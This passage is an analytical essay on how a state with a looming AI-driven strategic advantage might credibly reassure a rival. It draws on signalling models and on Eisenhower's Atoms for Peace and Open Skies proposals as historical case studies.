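According to *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026), penalties for broken threats also have these two effects. A large enough penalty for backing down either discourages irresolute states from making the threat or forces them to carry it out. Discouraging them is easier in this model because an irresolute state that stays silent may lose the disputed object but doesn't have to fight. In Patell and Guest's game, silence brings war, so an aggressive state has a strong reason to speak.

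### Why a sufficient penalty may not stay sufficient

Patell and Guest identify two further difficulties. One, which they call the *power shift problem*, is that penalties that look large today may look small to a state that has gained enormous power. Suppose domination was worth 20 to the United States, and it agreed to lose 25 if it exploited its advantage. If AI then made domination worth 100, the penalty would no longer deter it. Similarly, a sum that seems huge now could be trivial after several years of rapid economic growth.

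The threat of a damaged reputation has the same weakness. Other governments can punish a broken promise only while they still have something the promise-breaker needs, and a state with a decisive advantage might need very little. Voters may not object either, particularly if the promise was to an adversary and their country gained from breaking it. Yoder says that publics tend to punish leaders more for concessions than for toughness, and that allies matter only if they disapprove and could credibly leave. Survey experiments have produced conflicting results on how much promises of restraint bind leaders. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since a country might rather prosper and be admired than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough.

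A growing power's good behaviour is also weak evidence of its intentions. In the early 2000s China largely cooperated with US-led institutions, but some American observers pointed out that a China with hostile aims would have done the same, to avoid containment while its economy grew. Frontier AI could reverse these positions. If the American lead is about to produce far greater power, Beijing has the same reason to discount American restraint today.

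The *type shift problem* is Jervis's worry that a state's intentions can change, made worse by how much the state could gain. Leaders who sincerely meant to be restrained may change their minds once domination is within reach. No government has held that much power before, so its past conduct is a poor guide to how it would use it, and a nervous rival may expect the worst.

The risk that a trusted state will turn aggressive accumulates over time. In the earlier example, the rival would race if it saw more than a 25% chance of this happening. If the chance were 5% a year, and a state that turned aggressive stayed that way, the total would pass 25% in the sixth year, so a promise might be good enough for five years but not for ten.

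Patell and Guest's formula for this risk assumes that a state which turns aggressive will exploit its advantage. But in their model, a penalty larger than the gain from domination deters both types. A change of leadership then does harm only if the new leaders value domination enough to accept the penalty, or can avoid it. A penalty well above the gain from domination would solve much of the type shift problem, but the power shift problem makes such a penalty hard to achieve.

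Sawada and colleagues suggest another way to use governments' uncertainty about their own future intentions. In their model, a state decides in advance, through a law or an automated system, which sacrifices it will make as signals, depending on how resolved it later turns out to be. Because the state is committed to the rule, these sacrifices can be small and need only be easy to tell apart. The model is about willingness to fight, but a similar law might require any future government to announce publicly that it was lifting a limit on AI. The law would need to bind even a government that wanted to lift the limit in secret, since that is the government the rival worries about.

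### A rival that has doubts

These results describe the hardest case, in which the rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive strategic advantage. A real rival would be less certain and would therefore expect less harm from holding back.

In the earlier example, a rival that would lose 60 if exploited and 15 by racing could tolerate at most a 25% chance that the United States is aggressive. Suppose the rival now sees a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that the United States will gain one, for a combined chance of 42%. Counting only the loss from a decisive advantage, the rival can now tolerate almost a 60% chance of aggression. If it starts out 70% sure that the United States is aggressive, reassurance has to lower that by little more than ten percentage points instead of forty-five.

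Signals far too weak to work in the hardest case could achieve this. Statements that officials repeat over many years, a record of keeping agreements, and moderate penalties for breaking them might each shift the rival's estimate slightly.

Doubt about whether a state will gain the advantage still doesn't make sunk costs informative. Even if an aggressive state has only a 10% chance of gaining it, avoiding the war is worth 12 to that state and 10 to a restrained one, so the aggressive state can copy any expense the restrained one will bear. Doubt softens the result only by reducing how much reassurance the rival needs.

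A convincing demonstration removes the rival's doubts. If it raised the combined chance from 42% to 90%, the rival could tolerate only about a 28% chance of aggression.

### Why Kydd is more hopeful

Kydd finds that restrained states can always reassure each other, while Patell and Guest find that in the hardest case most signals fail. Their models differ mainly in what an aggressive state must give up to look restrained. In Kydd's game it passes up an immediate chance to exploit the other side, but in Patell and Guest's it has nothing to exploit until the end, so it loses nothing by waiting except what it gives up to send the signal. This reverses Kydd's condition that the trustworthy state must be more willing to take risks for cooperation, because the aggressive state has more to gain from keeping the peace.

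Kydd's own game leads to much the same conclusion when the later stakes are large enough. If everything the two states could do to each other today amounted to 1% of what would be at stake once one of them had a decisive advantage, the first meeting would fully separate aggressive states from the others only when trust was about 0.5%. At higher levels of trust, an aggressive state would cooperate at least some of the time and wait for the larger stakes. Kydd assumes that states can find a first step of the right size, but a decisive advantage may be so valuable that no such step exists.

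Patell and Guest's assumption fits a state that expects to dominate soon and has little to gain from its rival before then. Kydd's fits a long rivalry in which each side could take something from the other now. The United States and China are probably in between. Either could already use AI to break into the other's networks or to gain an edge in a regional dispute, so an aggressive government would lose something today by giving up such uses.

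A promise's credibility also depends on how long an aggressive government would have to pretend. *A Question of Costliness* (Haynes 2019) models a rival that knows neither the other state's goals nor how patient it is. Under some conditions, impatience makes signals more credible, because an impatient state is less willing to accept the short-term sacrifices of pretending. Under others, impatience encourages hedging, and even a benign state then struggles to make its intentions clear. An aggressive government that expects a decisive advantage next year would not have to wait long. If the advantage is ten years off, it must give up present gains for a decade, and its leaders may be out of office before they benefit from the deception.

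The rival can also make pretending less rewarding. Yoder suggests limited containment that the rival maintains whatever the other state does. Suppose Beijing always kept up a modest AI programme and some precautions, so that avoiding a full race was worth 20 instead of 30 to an aggressive United States, and 8 instead of 10 to a restrained one. If a limit reduced the aggressive type's payoff by 25 and the restrained type's by 5, only the restrained type would accept it. Without the precautions, both types would accept it.

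## What did Atoms for Peace reveal, offer and achieve?

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly how destructive American nuclear weapons had become, and offered to hand some of the material for making them to an international agency. The speech and the programme that grew out of it both became known as Atoms for Peace. The speech combined disclosure of strength with reassurance in about twenty minutes, and historians can compare it with what American officials were writing in secret at the time.

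### From candour to an offer

The disclosure came first, and its main audience was American. In April 1952 President Harry Truman's administration appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In January 1953 the panel warned that the Soviet Union would at some point have "enough" bombs to destroy American society, however many more the United States had. The panel's estimate of "enough", quoted in NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), ranged from 600 bombs to 15,000, depending largely on how many bombers American defences could stop. The Soviets might have 600 within a few years.

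The panel worried that as one government got close to that point, the other might attack to stop it, and then discover that it had moved too late. The panel wanted both sides to cut their bombs and bomber fleets until neither had to fear a sudden, decisive attack. It also wanted the next president to be franker about the arms race.

Accounts differ on whom this frankness was for. According to NuclearPolicy101, the panel wanted the facts to reach the Soviets as well as the American public. The historian Ira Chernus's *Candor And Korea* focuses almost entirely on the public at home. The panel thought Americans were complacent, and Eisenhower's officials wanted them to accept high taxes and military spending for years to come. In 1953 the White House started Operation Candor, a project to write one or more presidential speeches on the nuclear danger. C.D. Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological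 warfare, ran it. Eisenhower's chief of staff called the project "fiber-toughening for the long pull."

Jackson's team wrote draft after draft, but he and others found them too grim, and Eisenhower never delivered them. In August the Soviets tested a 400-kiloton bomb, with twenty times the yield of their first in 1949. Around then, Eisenhower thought of a bank of nuclear material to which both countries would contribute for peaceful use. His staff had already been working on the frightening half of the speech for months.

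### What the General Assembly heard

Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace Speech*, gave more comparisons than numbers.

| Subject | What Eisenhower disclosed | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The United States had carried out 42 since July 1945 | What each had shown |
| Atomic bombs | More than 25 times as powerful as the first ones | How many there were of each size |
| Hydrogen weapons | Yields in the millions of tons of TNT | Whether a bomber could carry one |
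| Stockpile | Many times the power of every bomb and shell of the Second World War, and growing daily | The number of bombs |
| Delivery | One air group could carry more than all the bombs that fell on Britain in that war | The number of aircraft and where they were |

The American public probably learned a good deal from this, but it is doubtful that Moscow learned much. It would have done little to help a Soviet planner judge whether the United States had 500 bombs or 5,000.

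Eisenhower also disclosed a weakness. He told the Assembly that even a vast lead in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack, and that no defence could make a country's cities safe. This may have been the most reassuring part of the speech's first half for Moscow, because it meant the American president thought a much smaller Soviet arsenal could already hurt his country badly. But he also said that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American armed forces, which suggested that the United States might use them more readily than before.

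Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, make joint contributions of uranium and fissionable material (enriched uranium or plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb) to a new agency under the United Nations. The agency would guard the material and allot it to medicine, farming and electricity. He said the first contributions would probably be small, and he left the ratio of American to Soviet shares to private talks. He did not offer to stop testing or making bombs, or promise not to use them first.

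The plan's one real strength was that, as Eisenhower pointed out, it could start without a system of worldwide inspection, the issue that had stalled earlier negotiations. The agency could weigh the material a country delivered without visiting its bomb factories, but it would not learn how much the country had kept.

Most listeners remembered the peaceful proposal more than the account of American weapons. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience in Los Angeles the following April that the weapons account had taken up roughly two-thirds of the speech but had made surprisingly little impression. Strauss (1954) said that the proposal had overshadowed it in the press and that even the Soviet delegates had applauded.

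He thought that the new American hydrogen bomb tests then under way in the Pacific had reminded people of the first part. The tests also alarmed people, and on 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill on testing. The speech had paired strength with an offer, but within four months the United States showed its strength far more vividly, with no new offer.

### Could the United States afford it?

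Contributing to the bank would have been a smaller sacrifice for the United States than for the Soviet Union, because the United States had far more fissionable material and more plants to make it. According to NuclearPolicy101, the plan appealed to Eisenhower because his country could contribute and stay ahead, while large Soviet contributions would keep Moscow from ever collecting enough bombs for a knockout blow.

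Rough numbers show how lopsided this was. Declassified US figures put the American stockpile at 1,169 warheads in 1953, and outside estimates put the Soviet one at about 120. If each side had given up the material for 60 bombs, the United States would have lost about 5% of its arsenal and the Soviet Union half, and the American advantage would have grown from about ten to one to more than eighteen to one. Even if the Americans had given up 300 bombs' worth and the Soviets 60, the American advantage would have grown to more than fourteen to one. The balance would have stayed the same only if the Americans had given up about ten times as much as the Soviets.

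Because Eisenhower named no ratio, Moscow could not tell which of these deals he had in mind. At ten to one, the United States would have made a large sacrifice. At one to one, it could have disarmed the Soviet Union by half while giving up almost nothing. An American government bent on domination would gladly have proposed the one-to-one deal, and a restrained one could have proposed it too, so the first could easily have used the offer to pass for the second.

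Strauss had his own doubts before the speech. Eisenhower had asked him about putting nuclear material under United Nations control. In a secret reply of 17 September, *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, Strauss (1953) called the idea worth more study but impractical for the time being, because Washington knew too little about how much material the Soviets had and how fast they could make more. Contributing 60 bombs' worth of material would take half the Soviet stockpile if it held 120 bombs, but only 12% if it held 500.

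He also warned, as NuclearPolicy101 recounts, that the bank would not delay a Soviet knockout capability for long if Moscow perfected the hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb needs much less fissionable material for the same explosive power, so limiting material would do less to limit destruction. Moscow could have made the same objection to American contributions. The United States had tested a hydrogen device of about ten megatons in 1952, and could then give away a fair amount of material and still be able to destroy the Soviet Union.

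The actual contributions came later. In October 1956, Eisenhower (1956) offered the new agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium 235 in *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute*. The uranium came out of 20,000 kilograms he had already set aside for friendly countries in February, so the offer added nothing to what he had committed. At 25 kilograms per bomb, the figure nuclear inspectors use today, it was enough for about 200 bombs, and the American stockpile grew by more than 1,200 warheads that year. He also promised to match the combined contributions of all other members until July 1960. Matching was better designed than the original speech, because other countries could now see exactly how much their own contributions would draw from Washington. It also meant that if they gave nothing, the United States would owe nothing beyond the first 5,000 kilograms.

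### Propaganda or a sincere offer?

Historians who doubt Eisenhower's sincerity have plenty of evidence. Chernus reports that at a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboos around using atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. In October, weeks before the speech, the administration settled on a national security policy, NSC 162/2, that relied more heavily on nuclear weapons because they were cheaper than large armies. According to a History News Network article, Dulles had argued for a real compromise with Moscow that would benefit both sides, but Eisenhower overruled him.

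The historian Marc Trachtenberg takes the sceptical view furthest. In *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower* he argues that American defence policy rested on the assumption that the United States might have to strike first in a war, and hard enough to prevent a massive Soviet reply. That required a large nuclear lead. Moscow would never sign an agreement that fixed it in second place, and since American officials mostly understood this, he concludes that they went through the motions of arms control to satisfy world opinion. However, his main examples are the Open Skies plan of 1955 and a proposal to stop making fissionable material, both of which came after Atoms for Peace. He also recommends a 1987 dissertation by Charles Appleby that takes Eisenhower's efforts much more seriously than he does.

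The offer was also hard for Moscow to refuse. NuclearPolicy101 notes that poorer countries found the promise of nuclear power so attractive that staying out would hurt the Soviets politically. Washington would therefore gain something whatever Moscow did. Such an offer gives the other side good reason to suspect a trap.

There is also evidence that the offer was sincere, and the best of it comes from what the administration did in private. In February 1954 Dulles (1954), in *The Secretary of State to Foreign Secretary Eden*, told his British counterpart that he wanted to conduct the exchanges with Moscow step by step and with "maximum privacy". On 19 March the United States gave the Soviet ambassador in Washington a concrete plan. A government that wanted only applause could have stopped after the December speech and would have had little reason for secret talks.

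Eisenhower's private doubts partly support this. On 31 December 1953 he wrote to Jackson about what should follow the speech. He thought total disarmament largely unrealistic, because it would need inspections that the Soviets would never accept. He also asked what would become of the American position if atomic weapons disappeared. But according to the Eisenhower Foundation's summary of the memorandum, *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy*, he warned that the American lead should not decide the matter by itself. He thought nuclear weapons might favour whichever country was willing to attack by surprise, and he did not expect that to be the United States. He asked for a meeting to think the question through.

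His own military also resisted. In a document published by the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the administration that it was "most unrealistic" to expect any disarmament agreement with Moscow that would not seriously harm American security.

Eisenhower was most likely sincere in wanting an opening to Moscow and a peaceful use for the atom, but did not intend to give up the American lead to get them. That would reconcile the two sets of evidence. His sincerity did little to reassure Soviet leaders, who could not read his letter to Jackson. They saw the United States continue to test and build nuclear weapons while proposing a bank whose terms might require it to give up almost nothing.

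### Moscow's replies

The first Soviet reactions were scornful, but by the end of December the Soviets had agreed to talk. Their condition was that the talks also consider an unconditional pledge by all sides not to use atomic, hydrogen or other weapons of mass destruction. By February they had made a ban on atomic weapons their counter-proposal.

Washington's reasons to dislike the proposed ban were similar to Moscow's reasons to dislike the bank. The Soviet Union had the larger army, and Strauss told his Los Angeles audience that American nuclear weapons offset it. Even if both sides kept the ban, it would have removed the United States' main advantage and left the Soviet one in place. The United States would have been worse off still if only it complied. Each government had therefore proposed a restraint that would restrict the other more, and each could present the other's refusal as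 proof of bad faith.

In the private talks of spring 1954, Soviet officials, including Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov, raised a second objection. They asked how the United States expected to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by helping other countries build power reactors. A reactor that runs on uranium produces plutonium, and a country that separates the plutonium from the used fuel can make a bomb with it.

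According to NuclearPolicy101, the Soviets were right about this. Strauss had found a way to protect the material in the bank by diluting it in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker full to make one bomb, but nobody had worked out what to do about the plutonium that the reactors would later make. Robert Bowie, who directed policy planning at the State Department, then led a study of the problem, which recommended that the new agency run the plants that enriched uranium and separated plutonium so that individual countries would not need their own. But the agency did not yet exist, and only four countries knew how to do this work.

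An offer to share the benefits of AI could face the same difficulty if the systems or skills that provide those benefits also provide the dangerous capability.

The Soviet Union eventually joined the peaceful side of Atoms for Peace, but it never took up the idea of slowing the arms race by moving material out of weapons. American and Soviet scientists attended a large conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955. When the Soviets offered to show foreign specialists their atomic plants and share technical knowledge, Eisenhower and Strauss decided to welcome the offer and say they also hoped for a substantial amount of fissionable material. In October 1956 the Soviet Union joined in the unanimous approval of the International Atomic Energy Agency's founding statute, and it was a member when the agency opened in 1957.

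### The arms race carried on

In 1956 Dulles told Congress that the main attraction of Atoms for Peace, and of the proposal to stop making fissionable material, was to keep the Soviets from ever having enough for a "completely devastating attack". The programme failed by that standard. Moscow has never published figures comparable to the American ones, but the usual outside estimate is that the Soviets had about 2,500 warheads by 1961, some twenty times as many as in 1953. That was well above 600, the lower of the panel's two estimates of what it would take to destroy the American economy. The American stockpile had grown to 22,229 warheads, nineteen times its 1953 size, so the ratio between the two had barely changed.

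The speech did not cause the race, though, since both countries were racing before Eisenhower gave it. The Soviets had tested their 400-kiloton bomb four months earlier, and Truman had already ordered new American plants to make bomb material. Atoms for Peace therefore provides little evidence about whether a well-made pairing of disclosure and reassurance can keep a rival from entering a race. It does show that a vague and inexpensive offer did not visibly slow two countries already in one.

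### An agency, and a good deal of know-how

The programme's most durable result was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which still inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world. In Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014), the proliferation expert Peter Lavoy describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a refined version of what Eisenhower had started. The treaty offered countries peaceful technology in exchange for restraint, which would have been hard to arrange without an agency to check compliance. It came fifteen years after Eisenhower's speech and mainly restrained countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union, the two the speech had been about.

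The Americans accepted a weaker agency to get it founded. In the negotiations over its statute, their ambassador, James Wadsworth, proposed that countries receiving help with power reactors hand over their used fuel, which contained plutonium, for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, and Washington told Wadsworth to give way. The Soviets opposed this partial solution even though they had raised the plutonium problem two years earlier as a reason to distrust the whole plan.

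NuclearPolicy101 gives several reasons for the American retreat. Eisenhower did not want to put the agency at risk, and he doubted that economical nuclear power would arrive for at least another decade, so there seemed to be time to deal with plutonium later. Above all, his administration worried about hundreds of Soviet bombs and saw a few bombs in some new country as a much smaller problem. Congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 then established that even strict inspections could lose track of up to 10% of nuclear fuel production, and that the agency would probably discover a diversion only after it had happened.

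Meanwhile the sharing went ahead quickly. Congress changed the law in 1954 so that the United States could supply nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. American agencies declassified research and trained foreign scientists, and by October 1956 the United States had agreements with 37 countries. At the Geneva conference the French went further than anyone had planned and shared all they knew about extracting plutonium from used fuel.

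India's case shows how the programme could help spread nuclear weapons. In 1955 India became the first country to receive nuclear material under the programme, which also trained some Indian scientists. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Homi Sethna, who later chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, called the original cooperation agreement "the bedrock on which our nuclear program has been built." According to Distillations, the test angered Pakistan, which set out to build its own bomb with help from scientists trained under the same programme. In *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* (2024), Henry Sokolski, a long-standing critic, calls peaceful nuclear power "a political gambit from the start."

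India might have built a bomb without civilian nuclear help, so its case alone cannot show that such help generally spreads weapons. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested the claim more broadly in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced a military threat.

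Nicholas Miller disagrees in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb. He accepts that an energy programme gives a country more of the technical skill needed to build one. But he argues that the programme also makes other governments more likely to notice secret weapons work, and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel and parts.

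The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counts agreements to help and Miller counts energy programmes. India received training and a research reactor in the 1950s, long before it had power stations that could give a supplier leverage. Such help passes on skills at once, but the leverage comes later, if at all.

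## Why did the Soviet Union reject Open Skies?

Eisenhower made the Soviets a second offer about nineteen months after Atoms for Peace, this time in person, at a Geneva summit with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France. On 21 July 1955, he proposed that the Americans and Soviets give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other take as many aerial photographs as they liked (Eisenhower, 1955, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*). He wanted to begin immediately.

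The Atoms for Peace speech described American strength in one part and made a peaceful offer in another. In Open Skies, the disclosure was itself the reassurance, because a Soviet government that could see every American airfield would have less reason to fear a surprise attack. But the plan required the Soviets to disclose just as much in return.

### The panel at Quantico

The idea came from a meeting of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, organised in June at the Quantico marine base in Virginia. *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) explains that the experts heard the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power but might lose that advantage over the next five years. They wanted a summit proposal that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. They thought an arms agreement without inspection was worthless, so the best test was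 how much inspection Moscow would accept. If Moscow failed the test, the United States could spend heavily to stay ahead.

Max Millikan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested inspection from the air. The panel's report of 10 June recommended an agreement on mutual inspection that would not limit any weapons until both sides had learned how well inspection worked. It also recommended a convention allowing any country's aircraft to fly over any other country for peaceful purposes.

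The test could not distinguish a Soviet government planning aggression from one that feared an attack and depended on secrecy to survive it, since either would refuse to open its territory. The panel would have treated refusal as grounds for an American build-up in both cases.

Some officials thought the panel was naive for a different reason. In a memorandum titled *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, Corso (1955), an army lieutenant colonel, attacked the panel's premise that Soviet leaders were acting out of fear of American strength. He called the premise illusory, given the size of the communist armies, and wrote that communists could not be trusted as long as they were communists. His reasoning resembled the deterrence model, while the panel relied partly on the spiral model.

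Dulles had doubts too. On 12 July, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), he complained to Rockefeller about a booklet for the president called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva", much of which contradicted his department's policy. Boulden writes that Dulles worried that a proposal made for immediate effect might later harm American interests. On the evening of 20 July he decided to support the idea because it offered "drama and substance" at no risk to the United States.

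### Equal terms, unequal effects

Over breakfast that morning, Eisenhower had told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, that he would agree to flights over both countries and didn't think the United States would lose anything. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Breakfast* (1955), his reason was that the Russians already knew where most American installations were. The US government's published history of the atomic bomb project had included a plan of the Hanford plutonium works, which he called "a perfect bomber's map".

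The Air & Space Forces Association's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) made the same point to American supporters of airpower. Anybody could hire a private plane and photograph 99% of the United States, and the article assumed the Soviets had done so. American planes that flew far into the Soviet Union risked being shot down, and camera balloons went wherever the wind took them.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this mattered. Suppose the Soviet Union has 100 bombers and the United States has 1,000, and that each side can destroy 90% of the bombers it has located. The Americans have located half the Soviet bombers, and the Soviets have located 95% of the American ones.

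| Bombers that survive the other side's first strike | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 55 | 10 |
| American | 145 | 100 |

Each side loses 45 surviving bombers, which is more than four-fifths of the Soviet retaliatory force but less than a third of the American one. The example also overstates Soviet capability, because the small Soviet force could hardly have hit so many American bases.

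Mutual photography might have given Moscow warning of an attack. But Trachtenberg reports in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower* that Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, said he could mount a surprise attack on the Soviet Union no matter how many flights there were. If LeMay was right, the Soviets would have given up their secrets for very little safety.

Photographs would also have shown how weak the Soviets were. At an air show earlier that July, by the usual account, the Soviet air force flew the same few heavy bombers past foreign guests twice to make them look more numerous. American analysts soon began to worry about a "bomber gap". Regular aerial photography of Soviet airfields would have revealed how few bombers there were.

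### The Soviet replies

Soviet leaders did not reject every kind of inspection. Over lunch on 20 July, Eisenhower asked Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and a wartime colleague, whether the Soviet Union could accept inspection of things too large to hide, such as airfields, long-range bombers and missile factories. In the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Luncheon* (1955), Zhukov replies that this would be entirely possible. But he kept returning to his main concern, cutting forces and abolishing nuclear weapons.

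When Eisenhower made his proposal the next day, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sounded encouraging, but Khrushchev, who led the Communist Party, rejected the plan at the buffet afterwards. The American ambassador to Moscow, Bohlen (1955), described the reaction as "100 percent negative" in his notes, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev said the plan would merely confirm the scraps of information that both intelligence services already had, while leaving armaments as they were or even letting them grow. Zhukov agreed. Eisenhower remarked that Zhukov would have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. The two Soviet leaders replied that this was true in wartime.

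According to Eisenhower's memoirs, which Boulden quotes, Khrushchev called the idea "a bald espionage plot". Yet Bohlen noted that Khrushchev was polite and said he was convinced the president was sincere. If Khrushchev meant this, more evidence of Eisenhower's good faith would not have changed his answer, because he objected to what the photographs would reveal.

Moscow gave different reasons in public. Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet in early August that aerial photography would not work because both countries were so large that they could hide anything. This is hard to reconcile with the charge of espionage, because spies would have no use for photographs that revealed nothing. Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower on 19 September that he had no objection in principle to exchanging military information, but wanted every state to give it to an international body. He also complained that the plan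 left out forces and bases in other countries.

This was a reasonable complaint, since American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe and Asia. On 7 October the United States offered to extend the flights to overseas bases. A few days later Eisenhower, who had suffered a heart attack in September, replied briefly in his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955). He agreed to add the ground inspectors Moscow wanted, but wrote that a full answer would have to wait until his doctors let him do more. The Soviets still refused, and he did not answer Bulganin's questions fully until March 1956.

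### The rival plan

Boulden thinks the Soviets objected mainly to the lack of arms reductions. They had offered their own programme on 10 May, ten weeks before Open Skies. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) describes a package of troop cuts, a ban on nuclear tests and the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons. Observers would watch large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to guard against surprise attack. The Soviets also admitted for the first time that a country could hide nuclear weapons from any inspector.

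Observers at fixed posts would have learned far less about the Soviet Union than aircraft with cameras. They might have spotted an army assembling, but as the Air & Space Forces Association pointed out, bombers or missiles could strike before an army moved. Washington added the posts to its plan but still insisted on the flights.

In its May programme, the Soviet Union also accepted a Western proposal to limit the United States, the Soviet Union and China to 1 to 1.5 million troops each. According to the Air & Space Forces Association, the United States had suggested this in 1952 believing that the communists would never agree. When they did, American officials realised that the limit would force them to abandon many overseas bases or leave them nearly empty. On 6 September 1955 the American negotiator, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on all the disarmament positions the United States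 had taken before the summit, which in practice shelved them. Soviet diplomats therefore saw the United States back away from an offer they had accepted while it pressed them to accept Open Skies.

Both sides later softened their positions slightly. In November 1955 Molotov said that Moscow might accept aerial photography in the final stage of a disarmament agreement. The Air & Space Forces Association thought he knew this stage would never come. In 1956 the Americans proposed a trial over 20,000 to 30,000 square miles with no sensitive installations. That summer they stopped insisting that aerial inspection come before any disarmament. The association judged that this concession would have brought the two sides very close if it had been made six months earlier. But by then the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, was calling the flights "notorious" and denying they had anything to do with disarmament.

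In November 1956 the Soviet Union offered to consider aerial photography within 800 kilometres on either side of the line dividing Europe. That would have covered West Germany and much of France, but very little Soviet territory. On 20 July 1955 the Americans and British had discussed a similar trial inspection system that would have left out the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain. Moscow might have accepted such a plan at Geneva, because it would have exposed Soviet forces in Eastern Europe but not the bases the Soviet Union needed to retaliate.

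### Did Eisenhower want Moscow to accept?

Trachtenberg thinks American officials knew that Open Skies was one-sided and assumed the Soviets would probably refuse. He quotes Eisenhower as wanting to propose something "that we can do in our own advantage", and cites him as saying that the flights would help the United States more because it knew so little about Soviet installations. Trachtenberg's sources for these points date from 1955 to 1960, so some of the remarks may be hindsight. *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, a popular account, reports that Eisenhower later said he had known the Soviets would never accept, and had thought their refusal would make them look like the main obstacle to arms control.

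Some newspapers suspected this at the time. Time's *Ike's Proposal* collected reactions from around the world, including the *Chicago Tribune*'s complaint that "we are to prove Russian insincerity by demonstrating our own insincerity." James Reston of the *New York Times* pointed out that the exchange would be illegal under American law and that the White House had apparently not explored it in detail with congressional leaders. The White House would probably have talked to Congress first if it had expected a quick acceptance.

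Others were moved. London's *News Chronicle* said it might have suspected a political manoeuvre from anyone but Eisenhower, but that people in the room had seen a man saying what he deeply felt. It also gave the proposal almost no chance of being accepted.

The Americans' next steps support the more charitable view that the offer was sincere. In late August they gave the United Nations disarmament subcommittee a detailed plan. The two countries would exchange similar kinds of information simultaneously, observers would check it on the spot, and a representative of the host country would ride on every flight. The American concessions of the following year are hard to explain if the offer was only for show, because each made Soviet acceptance more likely.

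Eisenhower probably wanted the Soviet Union to accept Open Skies but expected it to refuse. The United States stood to gain from either answer. But his wish for acceptance could not show Moscow that American intentions were benign, because a president planning a first strike would have wanted Soviet blueprints even more. A restrained government would give up little by making the offer, and an aggressive one would gain a list of targets if Moscow accepted.

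The publicity campaign may have made acceptance less likely. As Washington praised aerial inspection more, Moscow asked for more in return. The Air & Space Forces Association compared the United States to a customer who tells the only dealer in town that he must have a certain car. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to Open Skies and the Soviet ground posts, but it also called for whatever disarmament was already feasible. Britain and France, whose voters wanted arms cuts, were uncomfortable with inspection alone.

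### Photographs without permission

Eisenhower had another way to get the photographs. In November 1954, eight months before Geneva, he had approved the secret development of the U-2, a spy plane that could fly above the reach of Soviet fighters. It made its first test flight within two weeks of the summit's end and began crossing the Soviet Union in July 1956. Radar operators in the Soviet bloc detected all of the first eight missions. Soviet leaders therefore knew that the United States was taking the photographs they had refused to allow, but they could not yet stop the flights.

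On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, and the summit that opened in Paris two weeks later collapsed. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* reports that Khrushchev still insisted that inspection must wait for disarmament. He said that once countries had disarmed, they would be open and could accept any kind of control.

That August, an American satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The Soviets had working spy satellites by 1962, and in 1972 the two governments agreed by treaty not to interfere with the satellites that checked compliance with their arms agreements.

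Reconnaissance photographs reassured the United States, which was the stronger side. U-2 pictures helped show that the bomber gap did not exist, and satellite pictures later helped show the same about the missile gap. Soviet leaders were not similarly reassured to learn that the Americans could now see how few missiles they had.

### Why the answer changed by 1992

President George H.W. Bush revived Open Skies in 1989. After two years of difficult talks, members of NATO and of the former Soviet bloc, including Russia, signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992. Its terms addressed many of the old Soviet objections.

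| | Proposal of 1955 | Treaty of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The United States and the Soviet Union, with overseas bases added in October | The whole territory of every member, including America's European allies |
| Arms reductions | To be negotiated later | Agreed in separate treaties in 1990 and 1991 |
| Aircraft | Supplied by the country taking the photographs | The country below could insist on supplying its own |
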